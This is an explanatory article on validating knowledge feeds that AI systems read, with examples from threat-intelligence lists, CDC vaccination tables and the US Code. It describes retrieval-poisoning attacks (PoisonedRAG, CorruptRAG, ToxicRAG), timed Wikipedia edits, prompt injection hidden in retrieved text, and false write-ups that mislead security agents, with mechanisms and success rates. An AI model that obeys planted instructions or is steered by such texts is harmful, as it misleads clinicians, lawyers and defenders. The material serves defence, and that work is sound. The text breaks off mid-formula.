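# Validating the external knowledge feeds of AI systems: threat intelligence, clinical guidelines and legal codes

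## What a knowledge feed is and how it reaches an AI system's output

A knowledge feed is reference information that an outside organisation publishes and keeps updating, and that an AI system reads automatically. Common examples are lists of malicious internet addresses, treatment guidelines and consolidated statutes. Organisations connect AI systems to these feeds because a language model's knowledge stops at its training date, and because a hospital or a law firm wants answers based on a recognised authority. A feed also lets people outside the organisation change the system's output without touching the model or its code. Validating a feed means checking its updates for forgery, error and withdrawal, and the checks depend on how an update reaches the system.

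In computer security, a typical feed is a list of malicious domains. *URLhaus*, which abuse.ch runs with the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, collects web addresses from which criminals distribute malicious software. Security staff call such an address an indicator of compromise, meaning a technical trace of an attack that defenders can detect or block. According to *URLhaus API*, abuse.ch extracts the domain names from these addresses and offers them as blocklists. It rebuilds one of these lists every five minutes for DNS resolvers, the servers that translate domain names into network addresses.

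The medical example is the US vaccination schedule. A federal committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), recommends ages, doses and intervals for each vaccine in prose written for clinicians. According to *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)*, from the US public health agency CDC, the makers of health record systems turned this prose into program logic mostly on their own, and their programs often gave different results. CDC therefore publishes its own translation, which consists of a logic specification, tables of supporting data (version 4.65 dates from August 2026) and test cases. The makers of record systems use these to build clinical decision support, software that turns medical guidance into recommendations for a particular patient.

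For law, the example is the United States Code, which gathers the country's general and permanent laws into 54 titles and works later amendments into the text. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, updates the online version throughout each session of Congress, according to its *About the United States Code and This Website*. The Office calls each update a "release point" and offers it for download in several formats, as its *Release Point* (2025) shows, including XML, which uses tags to mark the parts of a document. Every section online carries a currency date and, if newer laws affect it, a list of pending updates, according to the Office's *Currency and Updating*.

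### The route of one entry

Section 247d-6b of title 42 governs the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and emergency supplies. Suppose Congress amends it, and a compliance officer later asks an AI legal assistant what the stockpile must contain.

The Office's staff add the amendment to their database and publish a new release point. The company that operates the assistant can download it from the Office or buy the text from an intermediary. PolicyRisk's *United States Code*, a commercial site, loads the Office's XML daily and adds AI-generated summaries. If the company uses PolicyRisk, then PolicyRisk is the provider and the Office is the upstream source, and an assistant that takes in the whole page receives the AI-generated summaries along with Congress's wording.

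A scheduled program fetches the new version, and a parser extracts the section number, heading and text from the XML. The parser extracts the currency date only if its programmer included that field, and anything it leaves out is missing from every later step.

Next, the software splits the text into passages, often called chunks. According to the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), very long passages can bury the central point, and very short ones can break up the meaning. Statutes are hard to split well because an exception may appear several subsections below its rule and end up in a different passage.

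An embedding model now converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). Training has adjusted this model so that texts of similar meaning receive vectors that point in similar directions. A vector database stores the vectors with their passages and indexes them for fast search. When the compliance officer's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and a similarity function scores the passages against it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) names cosine similarity as one such function. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *d* it is

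cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The formula does not measure whether a passage is true, current or genuine. If the old wording of section 247d-6b is still in the index, it will score about as high as the new wording.

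The database returns the few best-scoring passages, and a second model, a reranker, may rank them more precisely. The software then places them in the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes its answer from both. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced it, combining the knowledge in a model's parameters with an external store of documents, and showed that replacing the store updates the system's knowledge.

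Control over this route changes hands several times. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, separate those who create data, those who host it, those who define collections of it and those who select and use it. Applied to the three feeds, with the middle roles merged, the division looks like this:

| | Domain list | Vaccination schedule | Statute |
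|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the entry | Whoever reports the web address | ACIP | Congress |
| Puts it in machine-readable form and publishes it | abuse.ch | CDC | Office of the Law Revision Counsel |
| Fetches, parses and loads it | The company defending its network | The maker of the record system | The operator of the legal assistant |
| Relies on the output | Security analyst or blocking software | Clinician | Compliance officer |

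The operator controls everything from fetching to the prompt, though it often rents the embedding model and the database from others. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two trust boundaries on this stretch. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the system, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Between the two, the text sits on the operator's own machines and can look like internal material, even though an outsider wrote it. Of the 38 attacks the paper catalogues, 12 belong to the point where documents enter the system.

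### Text, rules and actions

The legal assistant retrieves passages from the feed. The model may paraphrase a passage, merge it with others or leave it out, so changing one entry has an uncertain effect on an answer. A reader can still check the answer against the cited section.

A vaccination engine uses its feed as machine-readable rules, without embeddings or search by meaning. The software compares a patient's age and earlier doses with the values in CDC's tables, so a changed value alters the result in the same way each time for every patient the rule covers. According to the American Immunization Registry Association's page *Clinical Decision Support*, version 4.65, released in August 2026, reverted earlier changes for influenza vaccine and for the combined measles, mumps, rubella and varicella vaccine because of a legal stay. A record system that loads the new tables will follow the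 older rules again without any change to its own code. DNS blocklists are just as mechanical. A resolver that uses one refuses to look up a listed domain, and the site does not load for the user.

The third use is as input to an agent, a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools. On 22 January 2026, the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) announced an interface for agents on GovInfo, its repository of official documents. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes how an agent can use it to search and retrieve federal publications live. The operator then does not need to keep a copy of the feed, and there may be no chance to inspect an update before the agent uses it.

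An agent's tools determine what it can do with a bad entry. Prompt injection is text inside retrieved content that the model treats as an instruction. According to Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, it may produce misleading text in a chatbot, but in an agent with tools it can run unauthorised code, leak data or set off irreversible actions. Sheh and Geappen suggest that a hospital buying an advisory chatbot with such abilities can use the contract to forbid the chatbot to consult any data host outside an approved list.

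### Feeds as dependencies

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They import packages that strangers maintain, those packages import others, and a tool called a package manager downloads them all from public registries. This network of authors, registries and build tools is the software supply chain. An attacker who alters one popular package can reach every program that includes it. Developers defend themselves by declaring their dependencies, scanning them for known flaws, fixing ("pinning") the version they use, and checking that the file they received is the one they expected.

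That last check relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, yields 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it impractical to construct a second file with the same string. abuse.ch publishes a SHA-256 checksum for one of its formats, made for the virus scanner ClamAV. The checksum reveals a damaged download but protects less well against an intruder on the publisher's server, who may be able to replace both the file and the checksum.

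A digital signature closes that gap if the signing key is kept somewhere else. The publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show that the contents are correct or that the file is the latest version. It also stops protecting the data once the file is parsed, because the passages and vectors that the operator makes from the file are new data. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide, treats signatures as the main proof that a model is authentic and hashes as a further layer. Both work just as well on a feed's files.

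Like a software package, a feed updates automatically, its content inherits trust, and many users depend on one source. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that RAG software automatically inserts retrieved documents into the prompt and that the model may interpret them as trusted context. Harris (2026), in *The House Is Under Maintenance*, reported on 9 October that the website of the United States Code had been down since 1 October. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel said in a notice that month that the site was running in a temporary format, with some functions unavailable. Such an outage affects everyone who relies on the site and has no copy at the same time, whether or not an attacker caused it.

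Software developers also disagree about whether to pin a dependency to a fixed version or update it automatically, and the same choice applies to knowledge feeds. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites one study in which pinning alone failed to protect against supply chain attacks, and another in which "floating", or taking new versions automatically, left fewer outdated and vulnerable packages in use. An operator who pins a vaccination schedule avoids later bad updates but keeps using the old recommendations after they have been revised.

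The likeness has limits. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast ordinary software, whose dependencies developers can list and verify before release, with agents that pick up documents and tools while running (*SOK*). Their model best fits an agent on the open web. A knowledge feed falls between the two because the operator can name every feed in advance but cannot predict which passage will end up in which answer.

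The more fundamental difference is that a feed's content can be false without being malformed. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but no equivalent program checks whether a feed's content is true. If someone changes a minimum interval between two doses from eight weeks to four, the value is still a number of weeks, the file still parses and the engine still runs. Security tools built for software packages are little help here. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) observes that research on traditional software supply chains commonly assumes that the harm ultimately takes the form of executable code.

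Publishers also run their own checks. abuse.ch requires people to log in before submitting entries, and it leaves the million most popular domains out of its domain blocklists to reduce false alarms. Both measures make false entries less likely, but neither confirms that a given entry is true. CDC's test cases are closer to a compiler's checks because they show whether an engine reproduces the published recommendations. But CDC issues both the rules and the test cases, so if it misreads a recommendation, the same mistake could appear in both and pass. A rule can also be correct one month and wrong the next because a court has acted, as with the legal stay of 2026, even though no one made an error.

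### Run time and training time

Corrupting a feed that a system reads while it runs is different from corrupting the data used to train its model. The Coalition for Secure AI treats corrupted training data as a threat to model generation. The false material has no effect until a training run, when it alters the model's weights, the many millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Because the effect is spread across the weights, no one can find the false statement there and delete it, and repair may require retraining on clean data.

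A false entry in a feed does not change the model's weights. It can take effect as soon as the system loads it, and in a RAG system it affects only the answers for which the search retrieves it. It is also easier to remove than an error in the weights, because the operator can find the passage and replace it with a correct one.

Both kinds of corruption can start with an expired domain. Sheh and Geappen describe an attack on training sets that consist of links to other people's websites. The attacker registers a linked domain that has expired, and the next download collects whatever is now on the site. A feed that passes on links instead of text has the same weakness.

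Deleting a false entry from the index does not always remove its influence. Some operators fine-tune a model on their reference material (train it a little further), and a passage's effect on the weights remains after it is deleted from the index. Agents can also save what they have read to a long-term memory, which Yang and colleagues describe as persisting from one session to the next. Many systems also store finished answers to save time when a question is repeated. An operator who withdraws a false entry has to remove its traces from all of these places too.

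## How a corrupted update gets in and changes what the system says

A knowledge feed can deliver a bad update for four reasons. Someone may submit false content to a source that accepts contributions, an intruder may take over the provider or its delivery channel, or the provider's staff may make a mistake. The update may also be genuine but disputed, later withdrawn, or wrong for the user's jurisdiction. The file can look normal in all four cases, and a check that catches one cause often misses another.

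### Four causes and the checks that reveal them

Feeds that take entries from the public can receive false ones. A contributor to a list of malicious domains might report a competitor's website, for example. If the provider accepts the report, it publishes the entry through its normal process, so the operator's hash and signature checks pass. Provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who changed it and when, might show that the only report came from a new account. Comparing the update with what other providers publish on the same matter can also expose the false entry, unless those providers copied it from the same upstream source.

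Cryptographic checks work best against an intruder who alters a file after the provider has signed it. In joint guidance with US, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. It also recommends an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. None of this helps if the intruder steals the signing key or changes an entry before the provider signs it. The operator then has to find the problem in the content, through a conflict with another provider's data or a wrong answer on the regression set, a fixed list of questions with known answers that the operator reruns after each update.

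An update containing an honest mistake also carries a valid signature, because it comes from the real publisher. The joint guidance mentions an upstream source that switches a measurement from miles to kilometres when the receiving system doesn't adjust for the change. A program that rejects implausible values may catch such an error. A regression set may also catch it, but only if one of its questions depends on the changed value. Comparing the feed with another provider's works well here because two providers rarely make the same mistake independently.

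A genuine change can pass all of these checks and still produce the wrong answer. For example, the vaccination tables that CDC revised after the legal stay of 2026 are authentic, but a later ruling could change them again. A federal statute can be authentic and current but still be the wrong law for a question that falls under state law. Comparing providers shows where they disagree, but a clinician or lawyer has to decide which to follow. Software can help only if each entry has fields for jurisdiction, effective date and legal status, and the operator's parser keeps them.

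The joint guidance also gives a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests ordinary drift and abrupt change suggests tampering. The agencies had trained models and their input data in mind. The rule fits knowledge feeds poorly because an amendment or a court order can change the right answer overnight, and a patient attacker could alter just a few entries a month.

### Content that changes after someone has checked it

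Much of the evidence on how outsiders get false content into large collections comes from a study of training data, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It describes two attacks that exploit the delay between one person checking content and another downloading it.

Split-view poisoning uses expired domains, as in the attack that Sheh and Geappen describe, against image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. Later users receive a different picture from the one the dataset's compilers saw. At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for about $60 a year. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05% for LAION-400M and at least 0.10% for COYO-700M.

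Shares this small can be enough to change a model's output. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on the result gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

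Their remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that a user's software can discard any image that has changed. But this also discards many harmless images, because website owners routinely resize and re-encode pictures. Of 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A feed of links to guideline documents has the same problem, because a hash can show that a document has changed but not whether the publisher corrected a spelling mistake or an intruder altered a dose.

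Frontrunning, the other attack, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Developers train on Wikipedia's snapshots, which are dated copies of the whole encyclopedia, instead of the live site. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot process visited articles in a fixed order at a steady rate, so they could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. An attacker could make a false edit just before then, and the snapshot would keep it even if volunteers soon reverted it on the live site.

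Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that someone reverts it first, so they combined their timing errors with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo bad changes. The estimates leave out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive addresses, so the researchers expected a real attacker to poison fewer articles.

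The figures are out of date because they reflect the domain prices and snapshot schedule of 2022 and 2023, and the maintainers of several datasets have since added hashes. The joint guidance repeated the $60, $1,000 and 6.5% figures in 2025 without the caveat about editing limits.

A page linked from a knowledge feed can change after the operator approves the link. If the operator imports an openly edited source at the same hour every night, an attacker can time a bad edit to land just before the import. Carlini and colleagues found that holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

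### Two conditions for a false text to work

Once a false text is in the index of a RAG system, it still has to affect an answer. Placing false content where such a system will find it, so that its answer changes, is known as retrieval poisoning. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for it. Let *D* be the clean collection, *Γ* the set of false texts, and *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *Γ*) the few texts that the search returns for a question *Q*. For a false text *P* and a wrong answer *R*, the conditions are

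*P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *Γ*)  (retrieval)

LLM(*Q*, {*P*}) = *R*  (generation)

The attack works only if the search returns the false text and the model gives the wrong answer after reading that text. The second requirement, called the generation condition, applies to the false text on its own, although in practice the model reads it alongside other texts. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the wrong answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside others.

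Their comparisons show that neither matching the question nor steering the model is enough on its own. When they planted texts that only repeated the question, the search returned all of them, but the model gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time on one dataset. The search returned none of the texts built to steer the model but not to match the question, and those texts succeeded 2% of the time.

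The most important comparison for feeds used ordinary false passages, with nothing added to help the search find them. These passages succeeded for 57%, 69% and 100% of questions on the three datasets. A false statement is often easy to find simply because it is on the right topic, so an honest mistake in a guideline can meet both conditions.

For the full attack, Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three public benchmarks. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the researchers added five false ones per question. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the system gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time or more.

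The attack was easier than the number of clean texts suggests. The researchers planted five false texts for each question, and the system retrieved five. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved texts were false, so the model had almost nothing true to read. The experiment shows that a model will usually follow its sources when they all agree on something false. It shows much less about what happens when one bad entry is retrieved with several good ones, which is more likely in a maintained feed.

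### Text that calls the right answer outdated

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planting only one text per question. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the text names the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the wrong answer as confirmed by the latest data. CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. In the same tests, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 52% to 83% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the search model.

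*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) turns the same idea into a story told in a single document. In the story, the old answer used to be accepted, but invented events overturned it, and several named institutions supposedly endorse the new one.

| | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Zou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
| False texts per question | 5 | 1 | 1 |
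| Models | Eight, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Success on Natural Questions | 88–97% | 85–97% | 86–91% |
| Success on HotpotQA | 93–99% | 84–98% | 74–80% |
| Success on MS-MARCO | 89–96% | 85–96% | 61–63% |

*The success rates in the PoisonedRAG column are for an attacker who does not know the search model.*

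The columns can't be used to rank the attacks, because the set-ups differ. Lu and colleagues searched much smaller collections, with fewer than 130 clean texts for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. When they ran CorruptRAG in their own set-up, it succeeded only 28% to 77% of the time, and ToxicRAG matched or beat it in every test. Each of their figures comes from one run of 100 questions. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, they report 88% in the main experiment and 71% in a later one with what appear to be the same settings. Differences of about ten points between these attacks are therefore best treated as noise.

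The evidence that a false text's wording matters is more robust. On Natural Questions, the search ranked a PoisonedRAG text first for 90% of questions and a ToxicRAG text first for only 47%. Yet with Llama 3 8B, the ToxicRAG texts changed 88% of the answers and the PoisonedRAG texts 32%. The ToxicRAG texts explained why the other texts were supposedly wrong, which evidently mattered more than a high rank.

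Adding more true texts as a defence did not solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Additional true texts are weak evidence against a text that describes them as out of date.

This method is especially relevant to knowledge feeds because their purpose is to replace old answers. A real amendment also names the earlier rule, says it no longer applies, and cites an authority for the new one. A false update exploits the model's preference for newer text, which the system needs. Many operators would consider a model broken if it kept giving the old dose or citing the repealed section.

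For the same reason, operators cannot solve the problem by filtering for suspicious words. Rejecting every passage that contains "outdated" or "latest" would also reject genuine revisions. It would not stop CorruptRAG either, since the attack still worked when Zhang and colleagues removed such words one at a time. The system needs to take an entry's date and status from the publisher's authenticated record, not from the passage itself. Filters that look for one answer recurring across several retrieved texts, such as the filter Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built against PoisonedRAG, work better against attacks that use many texts than against attacks that use one.

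### False facts and hidden instructions

All three attacks rely on false facts, whereas prompt injection relies on an instruction that the model carries out. A false fact about a vaccine interval changes answers about that vaccine, but an instruction placed in the same entry can have effects unrelated to vaccines.

Prompt injection and false facts also call for different defences, and a detector for the first does very little against the second. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to identify planted texts. It caught 95% of those that contained an explicit instruction, which cut that attack's success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which state false facts, and that attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean texts. Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material reduced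 the success rate of prompt injection from 78% to 63% and made almost no difference to CorruptRAG.

Instructions in a feed are most likely to be hidden in free text, such as the comment beside a malicious domain or the notes to a guideline. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a product review with a hidden passage that claims the user has approved a tip and directs the agent to its payment tool. They recommend recording the source, author and age of each retrieved document, along with a hash of the passage to reveal unexpected edits. They also recommend checking data from outside services against the expected format, which would catch a sentence in a field that should hold only "yes" or "no".

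Format checks suit structured feeds well, since most of their fields have a fixed type. Another suggested check, watching for commands in retrieved text, is harder to apply because statutes and clinical guidelines consist largely of commands. "The Secretary shall maintain a stockpile" and "give the second dose after eight weeks" are both legitimate instructions. A detector has to distinguish instructions to human readers from instructions to the software, and false alarms are likely.

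### What the experiments assume

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers placed the attacker's text in the collection themselves. *InceptionRAG* (2026) justifies this in the usual way, by describing collections that operators build from public websites or community-maintained knowledge bases. *PoisonedRAG* and *CorruptRAG* both cite the Wikipedia study to support the assumption that an attacker could insert text. That study estimated how many false edits would survive into a snapshot, but did not test whether they would change a RAG system's answers. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), a realistic attacker might edit one public paragraph, create one page or change one internal entry, but could not reliably place several coordinated documents. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular deployment would give an attacker the access they assume.

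Wikipedia, public forums and open web search meet the assumption that outsiders can add content. Lists of malicious domains meet it in part. Outsiders can report addresses to abuse.ch, but its login requirement and exemption for popular domains limit what they can get listed. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines how poisoned knowledge affects AI agents that do security work.

PoisonedRAG assumes that an attacker can add text to the knowledge base. The public cannot add entries to the United States Code or CDC's vaccination tables, so an attacker would have to break into the publisher, an intermediary or the operator's own index, or have help from an insider. For these feeds, honest mistakes and disputed changes deserve more of the operator's attention than might be inferred from PoisonedRAG's success rates.

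A closed feed loses much of this protection if the operator mixes it with open sources. Suppose a legal assistant keeps the Code and web pages in the same index. An outsider cannot edit the Code, but can publish a false report that Congress has just amended a section. The search may return that page, which has the same form as a CorruptRAG text, beside the real section. Signatures on the Code would still be valid because the Code itself has not changed.

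The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by taking 162 long questions about scientific claims and planting five documents for each in a collection of about 5,000. When the planted documents contained only two random words from the question, at least one reached the top ten results for 39.5% of questions. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. The study measured only retrieval, so some of these documents might not have changed any answer. Still, an attacker does not need the exact wording, and questions about a named drug or a numbered section are easy to anticipate.

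Real systems also process text more heavily than many test systems do. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting documents into passages and reranking the results weakened many published attacks considerably. At the smallest passage size tested, the best passage from a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. An attack adapted to these steps kept 81%, so the protection lasts only until attackers account for them. *Confundo* (2026) adds that researchers often test on documents too short for splitting to matter. This is less of a problem for feeds, where a single dosing rule or subsection may fit into one passage anyway.

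The results are also limited because the three attacks in the table targeted short factual questions from general benchmarks, not clinical or legal ones, and were tested on models that were small or are no longer current. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks suggest success rates for a single attacker can mislead when several attackers compete to plant different answers. The percentages therefore do not measure the chance that a false entry would make a particular hospital's or law firm's system give a false answer. They do show that one well-placed text can outweigh several correct ones, but an operator can measure how often that happens only by testing its own system.

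Software reads some feeds as rules, such as CDC's vaccination tables. A wrong value in one of these feeds takes effect without a search retrieving it or a model choosing to use it.

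## Threat-intelligence feeds: what a false entry does

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and the flaws they exploit, which security teams collect from outside sources to defend their networks. A false entry can lead a security system to block a harmless service, or to treat an attacker's server or an exploitable flaw as safe. Which error is more likely depends on the kind of feed and how the AI system uses it.

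### What the feeds contain and who can add to them

Indicator lists hold domains, network addresses, file hashes and similar traces. Attackers can change these easily, so indicators tend to be short-lived (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, 2025). An entry can therefore become false without anyone forging it. For example, criminals often spread malware from legitimate websites they have hacked. Once the owner has cleaned the site, blocking it hurts only the owner and the site's visitors.

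Other feeds describe how attackers behave. ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attack techniques and the groups that use them. It accepts contributions only from selected organisations and publishes a new version about every six months. Malpedia, a similar catalogue of malicious software and attacker groups, adds new sources daily. When Saha and colleagues compared the two, Malpedia linked to 15,699 reports and ATT&CK to 930. ATT&CK's selectiveness prevents strangers from adding entries, but it also means the catalogue omits many attacker groups.

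Vulnerability databases list flaws in software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the "Log4Shell" flaw in the logging software Log4j. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, write the records. The US standards institute, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The NVD copies each record within about an hour, and its analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

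Written reports are the most open kind of feed, since anyone can publish a blog post or a forum thread. Some organisations collect only from sources they trust, while others also use social media and criminal forums because warnings can appear there early. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites work that found tweets about vulnerabilities up to 148 days before the NVD disclosed them. It also describes criminals who announce data breaches that never happened or offer old stolen data as new. News media repeat such claims, and feeds sometimes include them before anyone has verified them. Victims of confirmed poisoning rarely disclose it, so how often it happens is unknown.

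### STIX and TAXII

Providers often exchange threat intelligence in a common format, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), and deliver it with a companion protocol, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). A STIX file consists of objects. Some describe a single thing, such as an indicator, a piece of malware or an attacker group, and others record how these are related. An indicator object must have an identifier, the times it was created and last changed, a pattern for software to match, and a date from which the pattern is valid. Optional fields include an end date, a confidence score from 0 to 100, the creator's identity and a mark showing that the creator has revoked the entry.

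A TAXII server groups objects into collections. The operator's software connects over HTTPS and can limit its request to objects added since it last connected. HTTPS encrypts the connection, authenticates the server and stops an intruder from altering entries in transit, but, like a signature, it does not show that the entries are true.

The optional fields are important for validation. If the provider leaves out the end date, or the operator's parser drops it, the system may keep blocking an address long after the criminals have stopped using it. A parser that ignores revocations leaves withdrawn entries active. If a provider reissues a copied entry under its own identity, the operator can no longer see the upstream source.

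### How AI systems use the entries

Shafee and colleagues divide the processing of written sources into five stages. Software collects the texts, and a model selects those about security and extracts indicators and attack methods. An analyst checks the resulting alerts, the system scores their severity and priority, and the security team acts on them. Simple pattern matching works well for extracting items in a fixed format, such as network addresses, according to SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*. Language models can add relationships that a report only implies. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists work on deriving detection rules from reports about cloud attacks and on ranking vulnerabilities by threat.

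The damage a false entry does depends on how it is used. In triage, where a model sorts incoming alerts, a false entry moves an alert up or down the queue, and an analyst may still notice the mistake. In automatic blocking, it takes effect at once. It can last longest as a detection rule, because the rule stays in the operator's own rule set after the provider withdraws the report. A faulty update to detection software can also crash the machines the software protects, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

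Adding an address to a blocklist can only cause wrongful blocking. A feed can make an attacker's server look safe only if the server's entry is missing from the blocklist, the server appears on a list of trusted addresses, or a text gives a harmless explanation for the suspicious traffic. Large numbers of false alarms can have a similar effect. Shafee and colleagues call an attack "flooding" when it sends so many plausible false alarms that analysts overlook the real ones or stop trusting the system.

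Operators also find out about the two errors differently. A company that loses visitors to a false block will usually complain, but nobody complains about a connection the system wrongly let through, so the operator may learn of it only from the break-in that follows.

### False write-ups and AI security agents

In *Poisoned Playbooks* (June 2026), Park, Choi and Nam tested when an AI agent will believe a written claim that a real danger is harmless. They studied agents that look for exploitable flaws in software, as security testers do. These agents search public write-ups in which people explain how they exploited a flaw or solved a practice challenge. The researchers wrote false write-ups, each built around one untrue technical claim. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write, and a single published write-up could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

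Their agent searched a collection of 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by meaning. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and the researchers repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They counted a false claim as adopted only if the agent's strategy depended on it, not if the agent merely repeated it in its answer.

The first set of tests used 11 practice challenges from Dreamhack, a site whose challenges are documented mostly in Korean, so that few English texts could contradict the false one. The researchers first gave the agent the false write-up directly, along with the challenge's files. The agent rejected some claims with both Claude models, adopted others only with the older model, and adopted the rest with both. In a further comparison, the false write-up was the only source on the disputed point, which the researchers call an "information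 monopoly". The agent then adopted the false claim in every run, on five out of five challenges with Claude and nine out of nine each with GPT-5.3 and Gemini.

Agents adopted false entries in three ways. Some dismissed a real flaw as harmless, some pursued a flaw that did not exist, and some identified the right flaw but used a method that could not work. The first is the most serious for a defender, because the real flaw stays open to attack.

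When the agent had to find the write-up itself, the false text usually ranked at or near the top of its search results. When the attack failed, it was often at a later stage, in the agent's reasoning. In one challenge, the agent retrieved the false text, compared it with the program's source code and rejected it. In another, the false claim was about how an outside software library interprets network addresses. Nothing in the challenge's files contradicted the claim, and the agent accepted it.

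The researchers then used 11 real vulnerabilities with severity scores between 8.8 and 10 out of 10. The false write-ups described supposed safeguards, such as a check on incoming requests or protection built into a parser.

| Vulnerabilities in | Evidence available to the model | Result with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | Well documented before its training ended | Rejected all three false claims |
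| React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | Published after its training ended; the claim concerned behaviour at run time | Adopted all seven |
| Redis | Published after its training ended, but the model knew how Redis isolates scripts | Rejected the claim, which an earlier model had adopted |

The agent rejected the false claim about Log4Shell but accepted the one about React, although both flaws have a severity score of 10. The two cases differed in how much information the model already had about the flaw.

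### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call the Verification Boundary, which sorts claims by whether the agent has the means to refute them. Let *c* be the claim, *S* the material in front of the agent, such as source code, and *K* the knowledge in the model's weights. The level *L* of the claim is

*L*(*c*; *S*, *K*) = L1, if *S* is enough to confirm or refute *c*

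*L*(*c*; *S*, *K*) = L2, if *S* is not enough but *K* allows a reliable judgement

*L*(*c*; *S*, *K*) = L3, otherwise

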